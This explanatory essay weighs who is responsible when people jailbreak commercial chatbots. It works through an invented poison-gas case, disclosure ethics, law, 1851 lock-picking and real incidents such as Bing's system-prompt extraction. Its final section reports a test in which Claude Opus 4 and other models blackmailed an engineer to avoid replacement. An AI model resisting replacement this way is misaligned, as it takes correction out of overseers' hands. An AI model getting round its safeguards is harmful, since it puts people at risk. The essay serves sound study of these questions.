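# Who is responsible for harm when researchers probe the safety mechanisms of commercial AI systems

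## What is probing, who does it, and which harms are in dispute?

Probing an AI system means testing whether its safeguards fail, with or without the permission of the developer, the company that trains and releases the model. The safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. People have probed commercial chatbots since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Developers pay some of them, but many do it uninvited. When they get past the safeguards, people tend to dispute who is responsible for the result.

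An invented case illustrates most of that dispute. Dana, who works in a bookshop, spends an evening getting a chatbot made by a company called Halden to explain how to make a poisonous gas. She posts her method online with screenshots. Halden objects that she broke its terms of service and gave the public a way to do harm. Dana replies that Halden sells a product that provides instructions for making poison. Three weeks later, a stranger who has read the post repeats her method, makes the gas and injures a neighbor he has quarreled with.

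### Safeguards and the ways past them

Developers build the first layer of protection during training. They show the model thousands of requests it should refuse so that it learns to recognize similar ones, but this works only in part, according to a New York Times report that The Indian Express carried in 2026. Other layers operate outside the model. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check a conversation as it happens and block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic also analyzes past use for patterns of misuse.

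A jailbreak is a way of using a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, and a universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. If Dana's method yields only the gas recipe, it is narrow. If it also gets the chatbot to write malicious software and help with a biological weapon, it is universal, and anyone who reads her post can use it for all three.

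Anthropic also counts as minor the jailbreaks that only get through requests its classifiers block as a safety margin. These requests are probably harmless, so the person has bypassed a safeguard without obtaining anything likely to hurt anyone. The company rates narrow harmful jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, by contrast, the AI safety researchers Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call a limited jailbreak dangerous when it is aimed at a high-risk field.

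Anthropic considers it probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, though as a developer it has an obvious interest in that opinion. Matt Fredrikson, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly told the Times that determined people can get past the guardrails, sometimes without significant effort. He also runs a company that helps to secure AI systems, so his interest is opposed to a developer's.

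Part of the reason is that people can type so many different things. One of the 22 practitioners whom Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* described the search space as every possible combination of text, too large for anyone to cover. A developer cannot check all of it before release, and a tester needs to find only one input that the safeguards miss. Stricter filters also block legitimate requests. An attacker and a software owner may use identical words to ask for help finding flaws in the same program, so a filter strict enough to stop every attacker will stop many owners too.

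Still, models differ a lot in how hard they are to break. In July 2026, FAR.AI, the nonprofit that Gleave leads, estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro under $300 each, with $24 enough in Grok's weakest field. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. These estimates cover only the attacks that FAR.AI ran, and other attacks may achieve more. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. But because the estimates differ by more than a hundredfold, the fact that no model is perfect isn't enough to judge whether Halden did a decent job.

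### Who does the testing

Testers differ in whether they have the developer's permission and in how free they are to report what they find.

A developer's own staff have full permission to probe its models but the least independence. Much of their work is red-teaming, a term from military exercises for organized probing that imitates an adversary. They can test a model before anyone else sees it, but their employer decides what happens to the findings.

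Contractors and government institutes also work with permission, but from outside the company. FAR.AI tests models before release for developers including OpenAI, and after release for governments, among them the European Union's AI Office, according to *Adam Gleave*, an author profile in AI Frontiers. FAR.AI also publicly ranks a model made by a company it works for. This tie does not prove bias, but a complete outsider would not have it. A government body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Department of Commerce, which has tested Fable 5's safeguards, still needs the developer's cooperation to get early access to a model, though it is not a supplier to the developer.

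Bug bounties, programs that pay people who report weaknesses, temporarily bring outsiders into this permitted group. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its AI Security Institute called such programs potentially useful but warned that sorting the reports could take a lot of work. For the tests in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic invited 405 people, and applicants described themselves as newcomers, part-timers or hobbyists, or full-time bounty hunters. Most had tried jailbreaking before. A hobbyist who joins a program like this gains permission and often signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids sharing the findings. The same person can become an unauthorized tester by continuing after the program ends.

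An outside researcher probes a system without being employed or contracted by its developer. University groups, nonprofits, security firms and journalists do this, choosing their own questions and publishing what they find. They usually use ordinary customer accounts and accept the obligations that come with them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited independent testing for most sensitive flaws, and reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. They ask developers for a safe harbor, a promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow stated rules. Because they are researchers arguing for the protection of researchers, their account of the burdens is partisan, but anyone can check what the terms of service prohibit.

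Hobbyists who publish jailbreaks, such as Dana, have neither permission nor an institution behind them. No ethics board, editor or employer reviews her post before it goes up. She also shares online spaces with people who have other aims, including selling jailbreaks. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, Ryan Aliapoulios of Open Measures, which tracks threats across online platforms, said jailbreaking was once a niche interest but now has its own division of labor, with some platforms used for developing methods together and others for selling.

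### What testers say they want

The best-known evidence on motives comes from a small, early study. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who deliberately provoked abnormal output from language models. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, when formal red teams for such models barely existed. The researchers first approached the most active people in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each for more names. This led them to employees of Microsoft and Google, several academics, an artist, a game designer, a penetration tester and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. At least 24 of the 28 were men.

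Most of the interviewees, which the study defines as more than 14 people, tested models in their own time because they enjoyed it. Many, defined as 7 to 13, were also worried about what the technology might do if nobody tested it in the open. One wanted the public to understand that a clever opponent can break these systems immediately, even if the head of OpenAI might believe they are under control. Many mentioned the social credit that a good post brings. Some had a professional reason, and one said he hoped somebody would hire him to do it.

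None of the interviewees expressed any wish to do harm, and Inie and colleagues made "non-malicious" part of their definition of the activity. They concede that people would be unlikely to confess crimes to an interviewer. Another problem with the label is that the study was about people who share jailbreaks openly, so someone who sells a method or keeps it for private use was unlikely to enter the sample. One interviewee also joined the authors to help analyze the transcripts. Inie and colleagues published the peer-reviewed version in *PLOS ONE* in January 2025, but the study describes only one friendly community in its first weeks. Only one interviewee recalled being criticized for posting, by someone who thought that publicizing jailbreaks had turned them into a new passion.

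Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed a more academic group. Of their 22 practitioners, 15 were PhD students, and all of them had built or reused collections of test prompts. Several had taken up the work after seeing ordinary users share jailbreaks online. Others wanted to improve a technique, check models against the European Union's AI Act, or fix the problems they found. The researchers invited 16 practitioners from industry and three agreed to talk, so there is still very little on record about what motivates the developers' own staff.

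### Four harms

Dana and Halden talk past each other partly because they have different injuries in mind.

Dana means the unsafe behavior that existed before her test. The day before, the chatbot would have given the same recipe to anyone who asked the same way. Some unsafe behavior needs no jailbreak. One person Inie and colleagues interviewed tested a counseling model by telling it about ordinary problems, and it suggested suicide. Other users could have received that answer without looking for it. The interviewees often thought it mattered whether a user had to seek out the unsafe behavior. A person who goads a chatbot for twenty turns to get an insult will not be much hurt by it. But if the twentieth turn produces somebody's private data, the goading does not excuse the disclosure, because nobody knows how many turns the next person will need.

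Halden means misuse by people who learn the method from a publication. How bad this is depends on uplift, the help a person gets from a model beyond what other available tools would give. If the stranger could have found the recipe in a library, the uplift was close to zero, even though the safeguard failed and the neighbor is in the hospital. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much capability they add, how broad that gain is, how much effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easily someone can obtain the technique. A post like Dana's makes the technique easier to obtain, and if she includes wording that readers can copy, it also reduces the effort needed for an attack.

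Her choice of how to publish therefore matters. She had three courses open to her:

- Full disclosure means publishing a weakness with its details before the developer has fixed it.
- Coordinated disclosure means reporting the weakness privately and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline.
- Permanent secrecy means that the finder never publishes, by choice or because an NDA forbids it.

Dana chose the first option. Under coordinated disclosure, which security researchers developed for ordinary software decades ago, she would have accepted an embargo, a limited period in which the person reporting a flaw agrees not to publish it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is unsafe to post a powerful jailbreak openly, because others can use it until the developer fixes the flaw. Keeping a jailbreak secret doesn't guarantee safety either. The Times reported that some people hoard new jailbreaks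 so that they can use them before the developer blocks them.

A test itself can also do damage, even if nothing is published. Dana typed into a private window, so only she saw the recipe. One interviewee in the study by Inie and colleagues thought that something rude on the tester's own screen hardly matters, but that people who tricked social media bots into insulting others had harmed those others through the bot. The risk grows when an AI system can act, for example by running commands on other computers, because a test that goes wrong may then affect a machine whose owner never agreed to take part.

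The remaining harm is the loss to the company and its users through bad press, stricter filters or withdrawal of the product. If Dana's report is accurate, the customers who leave Halden because of bad press had been relying on a false impression of its chatbot, so it's hard to see what Halden lost that it was entitled to keep. The users' loss is easier to recognize. After a report of a way past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming. By then, users had already lost access to the model for a time, because Anthropic suspended it in June 2026 in response to US export controls. In Halden's case, the person harmed might be a chemistry teacher who has never heard of Dana but now gets refusals.

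### Four senses of "responsible"

The word "responsible" adds to the confusion because it has several meanings. It can mean that a person caused a harm, so that the harm would not have happened without their contribution. It can mean that they are blameworthy because they acted wrongly, given what they knew, intended and could have avoided. It can mean that they are legally liable and face a penalty or a claim under the law or a contract. It can also mean that they have a duty to fix the weakness or make good the loss, which can fall on someone who did nothing wrong.

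In the invented case, Halden, Dana and the stranger all helped cause the neighbor's injury. If Halden's chatbot, Dana's post or the stranger had been absent, nobody would have been hurt, supposing the stranger had no other source for the recipe. The stranger is most to blame because he meant to do harm. He is also liable for the injury, if the police find him, while Dana is separately liable to Halden. As Longpre and colleagues explain, breaking a developer's usage policy breaks its terms of service, which the company can enforce by closing the account or going to court. Halden would have that claim even if no reader had copied Dana's method. Even if Halden has been careful, it has a duty to repair the safeguard because nobody else can change the model.

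Different facts could change who is to blame without changing what caused the injury. If Halden's own staff had found the gap in the spring and the company had released the chatbot anyway to meet a launch date, much of the blame would shift to Halden. If Dana had told Halden first, waited three months and left out the working details, and the stranger had worked them out himself, she would still be one of the causes of the injury, but few people would blame her for it. Her reasons for testing, whether fun or worry, affect how people judge her conduct but not whether she helped cause the injury, and Halden's claim under the contract need not depend on them.

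## Is the finder of a weakness responsible for it, or the company that released the model?

Halden and Dana each have a reasonable case against the other, and both can be right, because blaming one person more doesn't require blaming another less. If Dana was careless, that doesn't make Halden's safeguards any better, and the stranger can be wholly to blame for making the gas even if Halden and Dana both made it easier for him. The cost of the harm does get divided, because the neighbor has one hospital bill, and whatever Halden pays toward it, Dana does not have to.

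### The argument against the company

The case for holding Halden responsible goes like this:

1. Halden built the chatbot and chose to release it.
2. Halden makes money from it.
3. Halden could foresee that some people would try to get dangerous help from it.
4. Nobody else can repair its safeguards.
5. Therefore Halden is responsible when the chatbot gives dangerous help.

The premises support different kinds of responsibility. Halden is one of the causes of the harm because it built the chatbot, and it has a duty to repair the safeguards because it controls them. Only its foresight is a reason to blame it, and only if it did too little about what it foresaw. Profit is harder to classify. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers should morally bear some of the costs that harmful uses impose on society, since they collect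 the profits from the good uses. This view concerns who should pay rather than who is to blame, since a company can owe money for an injury that it took every reasonable step to prevent.

The main objection is that even a careful developer could release a model that can be jailbroken, because nobody knows how to build one that resists every jailbreak. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (Williams-King, Le and colleagues, 2025) compares training models to refuse requests with the cat-and-mouse game between attackers and defenders in computer security. Negligence means taking less care than a reasonable person would, so one successful jailbreak doesn't show that Halden was negligent. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for suing developers, partly because it takes better account of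 the benefits that a risky activity brings to people other than the company.

Halden's critics can accept all this. A pool owner can't make drowning impossible but still decides whether to hire a lifeguard. Similarly, Halden knew when it released the chatbot that some jailbreak would work, but it still decided what the chatbot could do, who could use it, whether anyone would watch for misuse and how fast the company would react.

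Halden also chose how much to promise. If it told schools that teenagers could not get anything dangerous out of its chatbot, and a bookseller managed it in an evening, then the promise was false, even if no other company could have kept it. A more modest promise gives Halden only limited protection. A warning that the safeguards may fail helps customers decide whether to take the risk, but the neighbor was not a customer and had no say in it.

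If blame depends on what a company knew, the company has a reason not to look for weaknesses. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a similar problem with testing. A developer that tries hard to build an attack with its own model may succeed and find that it has no way to prevent such attacks. It would then have to admit that it is knowingly releasing a model that can be used for them, so it is better off not finding out. A company that avoids learning about a risk is to blame for its own ignorance, but the avoidance is harder to prove. People like Dana can help prove it. If a hobbyist needed only one evening to find the problem, Halden will struggle to explain why its own staff missed it.

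### Misuse that the model cannot see

In a March 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor challenge the idea that anyone can judge a model's safety by examining the model alone. They argue that misuse often depends on facts outside the conversation. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with a link to a harmful page. The model never sees that page, so it could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, someone planning a biological attack would mostly ask about ordinary biology, and a propagandist could ask for accurate summaries of true news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

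Suppose Halden's chatbot had written a polite email for a fraudster. No developer could have trained it to tell him from an honest sales manager, so it would be unfair to blame Halden for that failure. But Halden also runs the service around the model and can examine the hundreds of requests that one account has made, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider far easier than judging each request as it arrives. They would require anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse. They also point to the principle of the least cost avoider, which makes whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost responsible for doing so. With phishing, that may often be the email provider, which already scans messages and blocks known harmful addresses.

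So the essay shifts the developer's responsibility more than it reduces it. According to the essay, if safety were a property of models, a company would be liable when its model's guarantees failed and could otherwise relax. The essay suggests this convenience helps explain why people believe safety is a model property.

However, the argument fits Dana's case poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor set jailbreaks aside as "potentially fixable" and write about misuse that doesn't involve bypassing a safeguard. They also accept that some content, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used. A recipe for poisonous gas is less clear-cut, because a chemistry student might have a decent reason to ask how the gas forms. But Halden had already decided that the wording alone was enough reason to refuse when it trained its chatbot to do so, and it would struggle to argue afterwards that the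 chatbot lacked context.

How much blame this leaves with Halden depends partly on whether jailbreaks are "potentially fixable", which the cat-and-mouse comparison gives some reason to doubt. If developers can fix jailbreaks for good, a gap that stays open looks like neglect. If they can only fix them one at a time, Halden's blame depends more on whether it should have released the chatbot in that state.

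Critics mostly objected that the essay's title claims too much. Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections belong in the model and others in the system or setting around it, and that blanket statements excluding either don't help people choose between them. In the comments at AI Snake Oil, the newsletter that carried the essay, a reader who teaches law observed that societies regulate how safe planes and prescription drugs are in ordinary use, even though people have misused both terribly. Another reader said the essay confuses the claim that a model's properties are not enough for safety with the claim that they don't matter. That criticism is fairer to the title than to the text, which includes the statement that training models to refuse is not useless.

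Another reader criticized the authors' reliance on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what already exists. Even if a chatbot tells people nothing they couldn't find online, the reader argued, a company should not make every new product as unsafe as the internet already is. By that argument, pointing to the recipe in the library in Halden's case would show only that the company's carelessness had made little difference this time.

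### The argument against the finder

The case against Dana can be just as short:

1. Before her post, few people or none had a working method.
2. Her post gave the method to anyone who could read it.
3. She could foresee that some readers would want to do harm.
4. She could have warned the public without including the method.
5. Therefore she shares responsibility for the misuse that followed.

Most of Dana's blame depends on premise 4. If publishing the method were the only way to warn people about Halden's chatbot, she would have faced a hard choice between two goods, and we might forgive her for choosing either. She may say that this was her situation, because Halden would have denied a bare claim. She would have a point, but she could have let a few experts try the method, and Halden would have found it hard to dismiss their word.

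The more common defense, which locksmiths were arguing about in the 1850s, is to deny premise 1 and say that the people who would exploit the weakness already know about it.

### Hobbs and the locks of 1851

Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London in 1851, the year of the Great Exhibition, to represent the American lockmaker Day & Newell. He then picked two British locks that the public believed nobody could pick. *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015) describes the contests. Hobbs opened the first lock, made by Chubb, within half an hour. The second, made by Bramah, had stood for decades in the firm's Piccadilly shop window beside an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. Hobbs took 51 hours, spread over 16 days, to open it.

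The losers' complaints would be familiar to anyone who follows AI. Bramah's firm objected that Hobbs had worked under conditions only an experimenter could have, with the lock to himself and an instrument fixed in the keyhole throughout. Its defenders added that the lock was an old one without the latest improvements. Hobbs answered, in a note in Price's *A treatise on fire & thief-proof depositories and locks and keys* (1856), that it was identical to the locks Bramah was still selling. The firm later insisted that its new locks had steel parts where the old one had iron.

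People also disputed whether Hobbs should have picked the locks in public. The Times feared that lock-picking would catch on among people nobody wanted to become good at it. Some journalists declined to explain his technique in case burglars were reading, while the Illustrated London News explained it carefully and printed drawings of his tools.

In *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* (1853), Hobbs and Dodd responded to the worry that writing about weak locks would teach thieves. "Rogues are very keen in their profession," they wrote, and already know more than any book could teach them. They argued that honest owners need to hear when a lock is weak, because dishonest people will be the first to exploit it. They cited a recent scandal over adulterated milk, in which they said newspaper reports had made customers careful without teaching milkmen anything about watering milk.

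Hobbs sold locks, and Churchill shows that the contests were largely a form of marketing. When Chubb's foreman picked one of Hobbs's locks in 1854, Hobbs protested that it was a cheap model and that he had already disclosed and corrected the flaw. His commercial motive is a reason to check his argument, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

The Times's fear seems not to have come true. Two years after the contests, the Wolverhampton Chronicle, Chubb's local paper, knew of no robbery in which a thief had picked a Chubb lock. Price, a safe maker with no sympathy for the big London firms, asked widely and found no case of a thief picking a good modern lock. Thieves of the period used other methods. The gang behind the 1855 bullion robbery on the South-Eastern Railway, for example, copied the keys. Meanwhile, leading firms brought out better locks, and several inventors designed theirs to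 defeat Hobbs's technique. A picked lock may leave no trace, so such thefts could be undercounted, but the record still favors Hobbs.

The evidence does not favor the defense that rogues already knew the technique. According to a commentary in Price's treatise, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had explained it nearly twenty years earlier, but very few people knew about it until Hobbs "taught every lock-picker in England how to do it", or at least those with the right tools and fingers. So the rogues probably did not know already. Publication did little harm because they had easier ways to get in, or in modern terms, because the uplift was small. That defense is much less general, since it would fail for any method that gave criminals something they badly wanted and couldn't get otherwise.

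Churchill also finds that the contests made the firms so preoccupied with locks that they neglected safes, an effect neither side foresaw. In 1865, burglars in Cornhill wedged a safe open. A developer could make a similar mistake by blocking each jailbreak that makes the news while neglecting to monitor accounts.

The AI case differs from the lock case in two ways. A merchant who read about Hobbs could replace his lock without asking Chubb, though The Spectator, in *Locks Ruined* (1851), doubted that anyone could find a good substitute "in a hurry". The stranger's neighbor could not act on Dana's news, because only Halden can change the chatbot. However, Halden can change it for every customer at once, while no locksmith could visit every door in England. A few weeks of silence before publication would therefore improve safety more now than in 1851.

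The other difference is that a jailbreak is easier to copy than Hobbs's lockpicking. Hobbs built special instruments and had rare skill in using them. A burglar who read about him still needed the tools, a good deal of practice and some time alone at the door. With a jailbreak like Dana's, a reader on another continent can paste her words and get her result within a minute, so the commentary's condition about tools and fingers no longer protects anyone.

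### When somebody else already has it

Independent discovery can still excuse a publisher, but only if the people likely to misuse the method already have it or could get it just as easily without the post. If the others who know Dana's method are two professors and a security firm, the stranger can still learn it from her post. Her post changes very little if the method already appears on every forum where he would look. But if forum users have traded only scattered hints, and Dana assembles them into something that works the first time, she can't say that she only repeated what was known.

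Predicting that somebody else would soon have found the method is a weaker excuse. Suppose another hobbyist would have posted it six months later. Dana then gave the stranger the method six months early, and Halden might have closed the gap in that time. The strength of the excuse depends on how quickly people rediscover such methods, which is an empirical question.

Or suppose the other hobbyist posts the same method on the same night. Each of them can truthfully say that the stranger would have gotten it anyway. If that cleared Dana, it would clear the other hobbyist too, and nobody would be to blame for a publication that two people carelessly made. So Dana's responsibility depends not only on what would have happened without her, but also on what she had good reason to believe when she posted. If she had searched and found the method all over the internet, she has an excuse. If she learned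 this only after the neighbor was in the hospital, the method's availability was just luck and doesn't excuse her.

*Blind Compliance* (Ackles and Whitson, 2026) studies persona-based jailbreaks, which give a model an invented identity that is supposed to comply where the model would refuse. It compares one popular example with coercive control, a term from research on domestic abuse for a lasting pattern of domination by one partner over another. The paper describes its claims as "structural rather than moral" and says nothing about the intent or moral stature of any jailbreaker, although a reader could easily take the comparison as an accusation against the people who write such jailbreaks. Its argument also doesn't depend on whether a model can suffer.

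Developers commonly train models on ratings of their answers, which in the authors' view leaves a model inclined to give whatever answer its judge will approve of. Persona-based jailbreaks of this kind use that tendency to get past the safeguards, so they exploit something the training achieved. The authors studied only one jailbreak closely and warn that not all their conclusions will apply to others. If they are right, the finding points more to Halden's responsibility than to Dana's, because the weakness comes from how the company chose to train its chatbot. But nearly every large developer trains its models in a similar way, so that choice alone would be hard to call careless.

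Ackles and Whitson published the jailbreak because they reasoned that it was already freely available to jailbreakers, that few people outside those circles had studied it, and that they couldn't make their argument without reproducing its text. This is a better excuse than Hobbs's, since they could point to the places where likely misusers already had the jailbreak. It is still a judgment, because they did not measure who would read the paper.

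### The stranger's free choice

Neither Halden nor Dana made any gas. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that ordinary people and courts usually stop tracing a harm back when they reach a free, deliberate and informed act intended to cause it. The stranger's act fits that description, so on this view he caused the injury, and Halden and Dana only gave him an opportunity.

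This helps Halden exactly as much as it helps Dana. If Halden says criminals are responsible for what they do with its product, it cannot consistently hold Dana responsible for what they do with her post. Nor can Dana consistently blame Halden for the stranger's crime while excusing herself because he chose to commit it.

However, courts sometimes hold someone other than the criminal liable. In *Stansbie v Troman*, a 1948 English case, a decorator working alone in a house left the door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper, and a thief walked in and took jewelry. The thief had chosen freely, but the court made the decorator pay because he had a duty to take care to keep thieves out. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, includes a more general rule. If your conduct is careless because someone is likely to commit a crime, you can't escape liability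 because someone committed it.

Halden closely resembles the decorator. Its safeguards exist to stop people like the stranger, so if they were carelessly weak, his actions don't excuse Halden. The *Restatement*'s reasoning also applies to Dana, because the main reason to call her post careless is that somebody like the stranger might read it. The moral difference is that Halden took on the job of protecting people from its own product, while Dana had only the duty everyone has not to endanger others needlessly. That duty is stricter when a jailbreak could help someone make poisonous gas than when it makes a chatbot swear.

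Complicity, or taking part in another person's wrong, is a separate charge. In *Complicity, Cause and Blame* (1985), the criminal law scholar Sanford Kadish explained that if we don't regard one person as causing another's free act, the law needs some other ground for punishing those who help, usually that they meant to help. An American court applied a strict version of this requirement in *United States v. Peoni* (1938). Peoni had sold counterfeit notes to a man who resold them, and the court refused to treat him as an accomplice of the final buyer because he had no stake in what that buyer did. By this standard Dana is clearly not an accomplice, because she wanted to embarrass Halden and had no wish for anyone to make gas.

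Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin take a broader view of responsibility in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They hold that a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even without sharing its purpose. How much blame follows depends on factors such as how bad the wrong was and how much the contribution mattered. On their account, much depends on what Dana knew. She knew only that there might be one person like the stranger among thousands of readers, and Halden knew much the same about its customers.

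Either Dana or Halden could have known more. If a reader had asked under Dana's post whether the method would work in an apartment building, mentioning a neighbor he hated, and she had answered him, she would have been helping a particular man do a particular thing. If Halden's monitoring had flagged the stranger's account the week before and nobody had opened the file, the company could no longer say it had no way to tell him from other users.

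## How have companies responded when unsafe behavior was exposed?

Halden told Dana that she had broken its rules and given the public a way to do harm. Real companies have sometimes said the same, but they have also apologized, said the test was nothing like normal use, or pointed out that a newer model does better. Several disputed a test but fixed the problem it exposed within days.

The best-known cases are not a representative sample. Weaknesses that companies fix quietly or that testers find under NDAs don't make the news. Other results stay hidden for political reasons. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a two-day exercise in October 2024 in which about 40 researchers found 139 new ways past the safeguards of several AI systems, including Meta's Llama. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran the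 exercise with the company Humane Intelligence, but the report never came out. People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The famous cases therefore show what companies say when publicly embarrassed, but not how often they behave well.

### Tay, 2016

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that imitated the way a young American talks. Without any formal test being set up, users tried to make Tay say vile things, partly through a feature that made it repeat their words. Within a day it was publicly posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

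Two days after Tay's launch, Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft, published a post called *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people", apologized for the messages, and wrote that Microsoft took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Blaming the attackers is compatible with accepting responsibility for failing to anticipate them, just as the cases against Halden and Dana are compatible.

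Lee said that the company had built filters and tested Tay with many kinds of users, so the dispute is over whether it should have foreseen this particular abuse. It probably should have, because a bot that repeats strangers' words in public is an obvious target, and Lee called the gap a "critical oversight". Microsoft never brought Tay back, apart from a brief accidental return a week later. Its next English-speaking chatbot, Zo, steered away from politics.

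### Bing Chat, 2023

On February 7, 2023, Microsoft gave a first group of users access to a chatbot in Bing, its search engine. The chatbot was built on an OpenAI model. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got it to reveal Microsoft's hidden instructions, including its code name, Sydney, and posted them on Twitter. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, did much the same. When he later asked the chatbot what it thought of him, it called him a threat and said its rules were more important than not harming him. Then Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, published a two-hour conversation in which the chatbot said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

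Microsoft didn't accuse any of them of misconduct. A spokeswoman confirmed to The Verge that the instructions were genuine, and the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose he was glad the conversation was happening in the open. In a post about the first week, Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model or provoke answers in an unintended tone.

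On February 17 Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day. It said that most people found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more. But 1% of the conversations on a search engine is a large number, and long conversations weren't the only problem, since Liu had needed only a few short messages to get the instructions.

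### Shane Jones and the image generator, 2023–24

Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, spent his own time testing the company's image generator, which ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3. In December 2023 he reported what he believed was a way past its safeguards, and Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. By his account, Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete it, and he did. He wrote to members of Congress in January 2024 and to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board in March.

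In January, both companies said they had investigated Jones's technique and that it did not bypass their safety filters. CNBC's report in March makes this answer seem irrelevant, because it suggests that the filters can fail without being bypassed. Jones had found that ordinary prompts, such as "pro-choice", could produce violent images, and that other prompts produced sexualized women in violent scenes and teenagers with assault rifles. CNBC's reporters reproduced the results.

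In a statement to CNBC, Microsoft thanked employees for testing its technology and encouraged them to use its internal reporting channels. Jones said he had been using those channels for three months. Two days after the report, CNBC found that Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts. The timing was probably not a coincidence, although a company may block a prompt just because it is in the news.

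### OpenAI and The New York Times, 2024

The New York Times tested OpenAI's models for copying, so the harm in this case was commercial. When the newspaper sued in December 2023, it attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles.

In February 2024, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the New York Times's copyright lawsuit. OpenAI claimed in its motion that the Times "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products", that the results took tens of thousands of attempts, and that the prompts violated its terms of use. It also called the behavior a bug that it had committed to fixing. Ian Crosby, a lawyer for the Times, answered that the supposed hacking was just using the product to look for evidence of copying. The Times told the court that it had prompted the model with the opening words or sentences of its own articles.

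"Hack" was a poor choice of word because it suggests breaking into a computer, and OpenAI's motion describes someone typing prompts into a product that OpenAI sells. The number of attempts is a better point, if OpenAI can prove it, but it matters for only some of the Times's claims. If normal users don't behave this way, that greatly weakens the claim that people read the news through ChatGPT instead of subscribing. But one success in ten thousand attempts would be enough to show that the model retains copies of the articles. Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead in April 2025 without settling who was right about the prompts.

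### Meta's companions, 2025

In April 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported on hundreds of test conversations its reporters had held with Meta's AI companions over several months. The companions took part in sexual role-play with users who had identified themselves as minors, sometimes in voices Meta had licensed from celebrities.

Meta called this use of its product "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", but in the same statement it announced measures to make such use harder. It blocked accounts registered to minors from sexual role-play with its main assistant and restricted explicit conversations in the celebrity voices. Meta also said that sexual content made up 0.02% of its chatbots' responses to users under 18 over 30 days.

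If that figure is right, such conversations were rare, but they made up two in every 10,000 responses and happened to real teenagers, so they were not hypothetical. In August, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document on what its chatbots were permitted to say. The document allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children but prohibited descriptions of sexual acts. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, called the passages erroneous and removed them. The rules did not permit everything the Journal had found, but they make it hard to dismiss the findings as manufactured by the testers.

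### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmail test, 2025

Anthropic's own staff tested Claude Opus 4, and the company published the result in May 2025, on the day it released the model. The staff had the model act as an assistant at an invented company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. From emails, it could learn that the company was about to replace it with another AI system and that the engineer in charge was having an affair. When the emails implied that the replacement shared its values, the model still threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs.

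Anthropic acknowledged in the system card, the safety report that accompanied the release, that the setup left the model little choice besides blackmail and accepting replacement. When the model had more options, it preferred milder ones, such as pleading with managers by email. In June, Lynch, Wright and colleagues published *Agentic Misalignment*, which extended the test to 16 models from several developers. In one version of the test, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. The researchers knew of no case of such behavior in real use.

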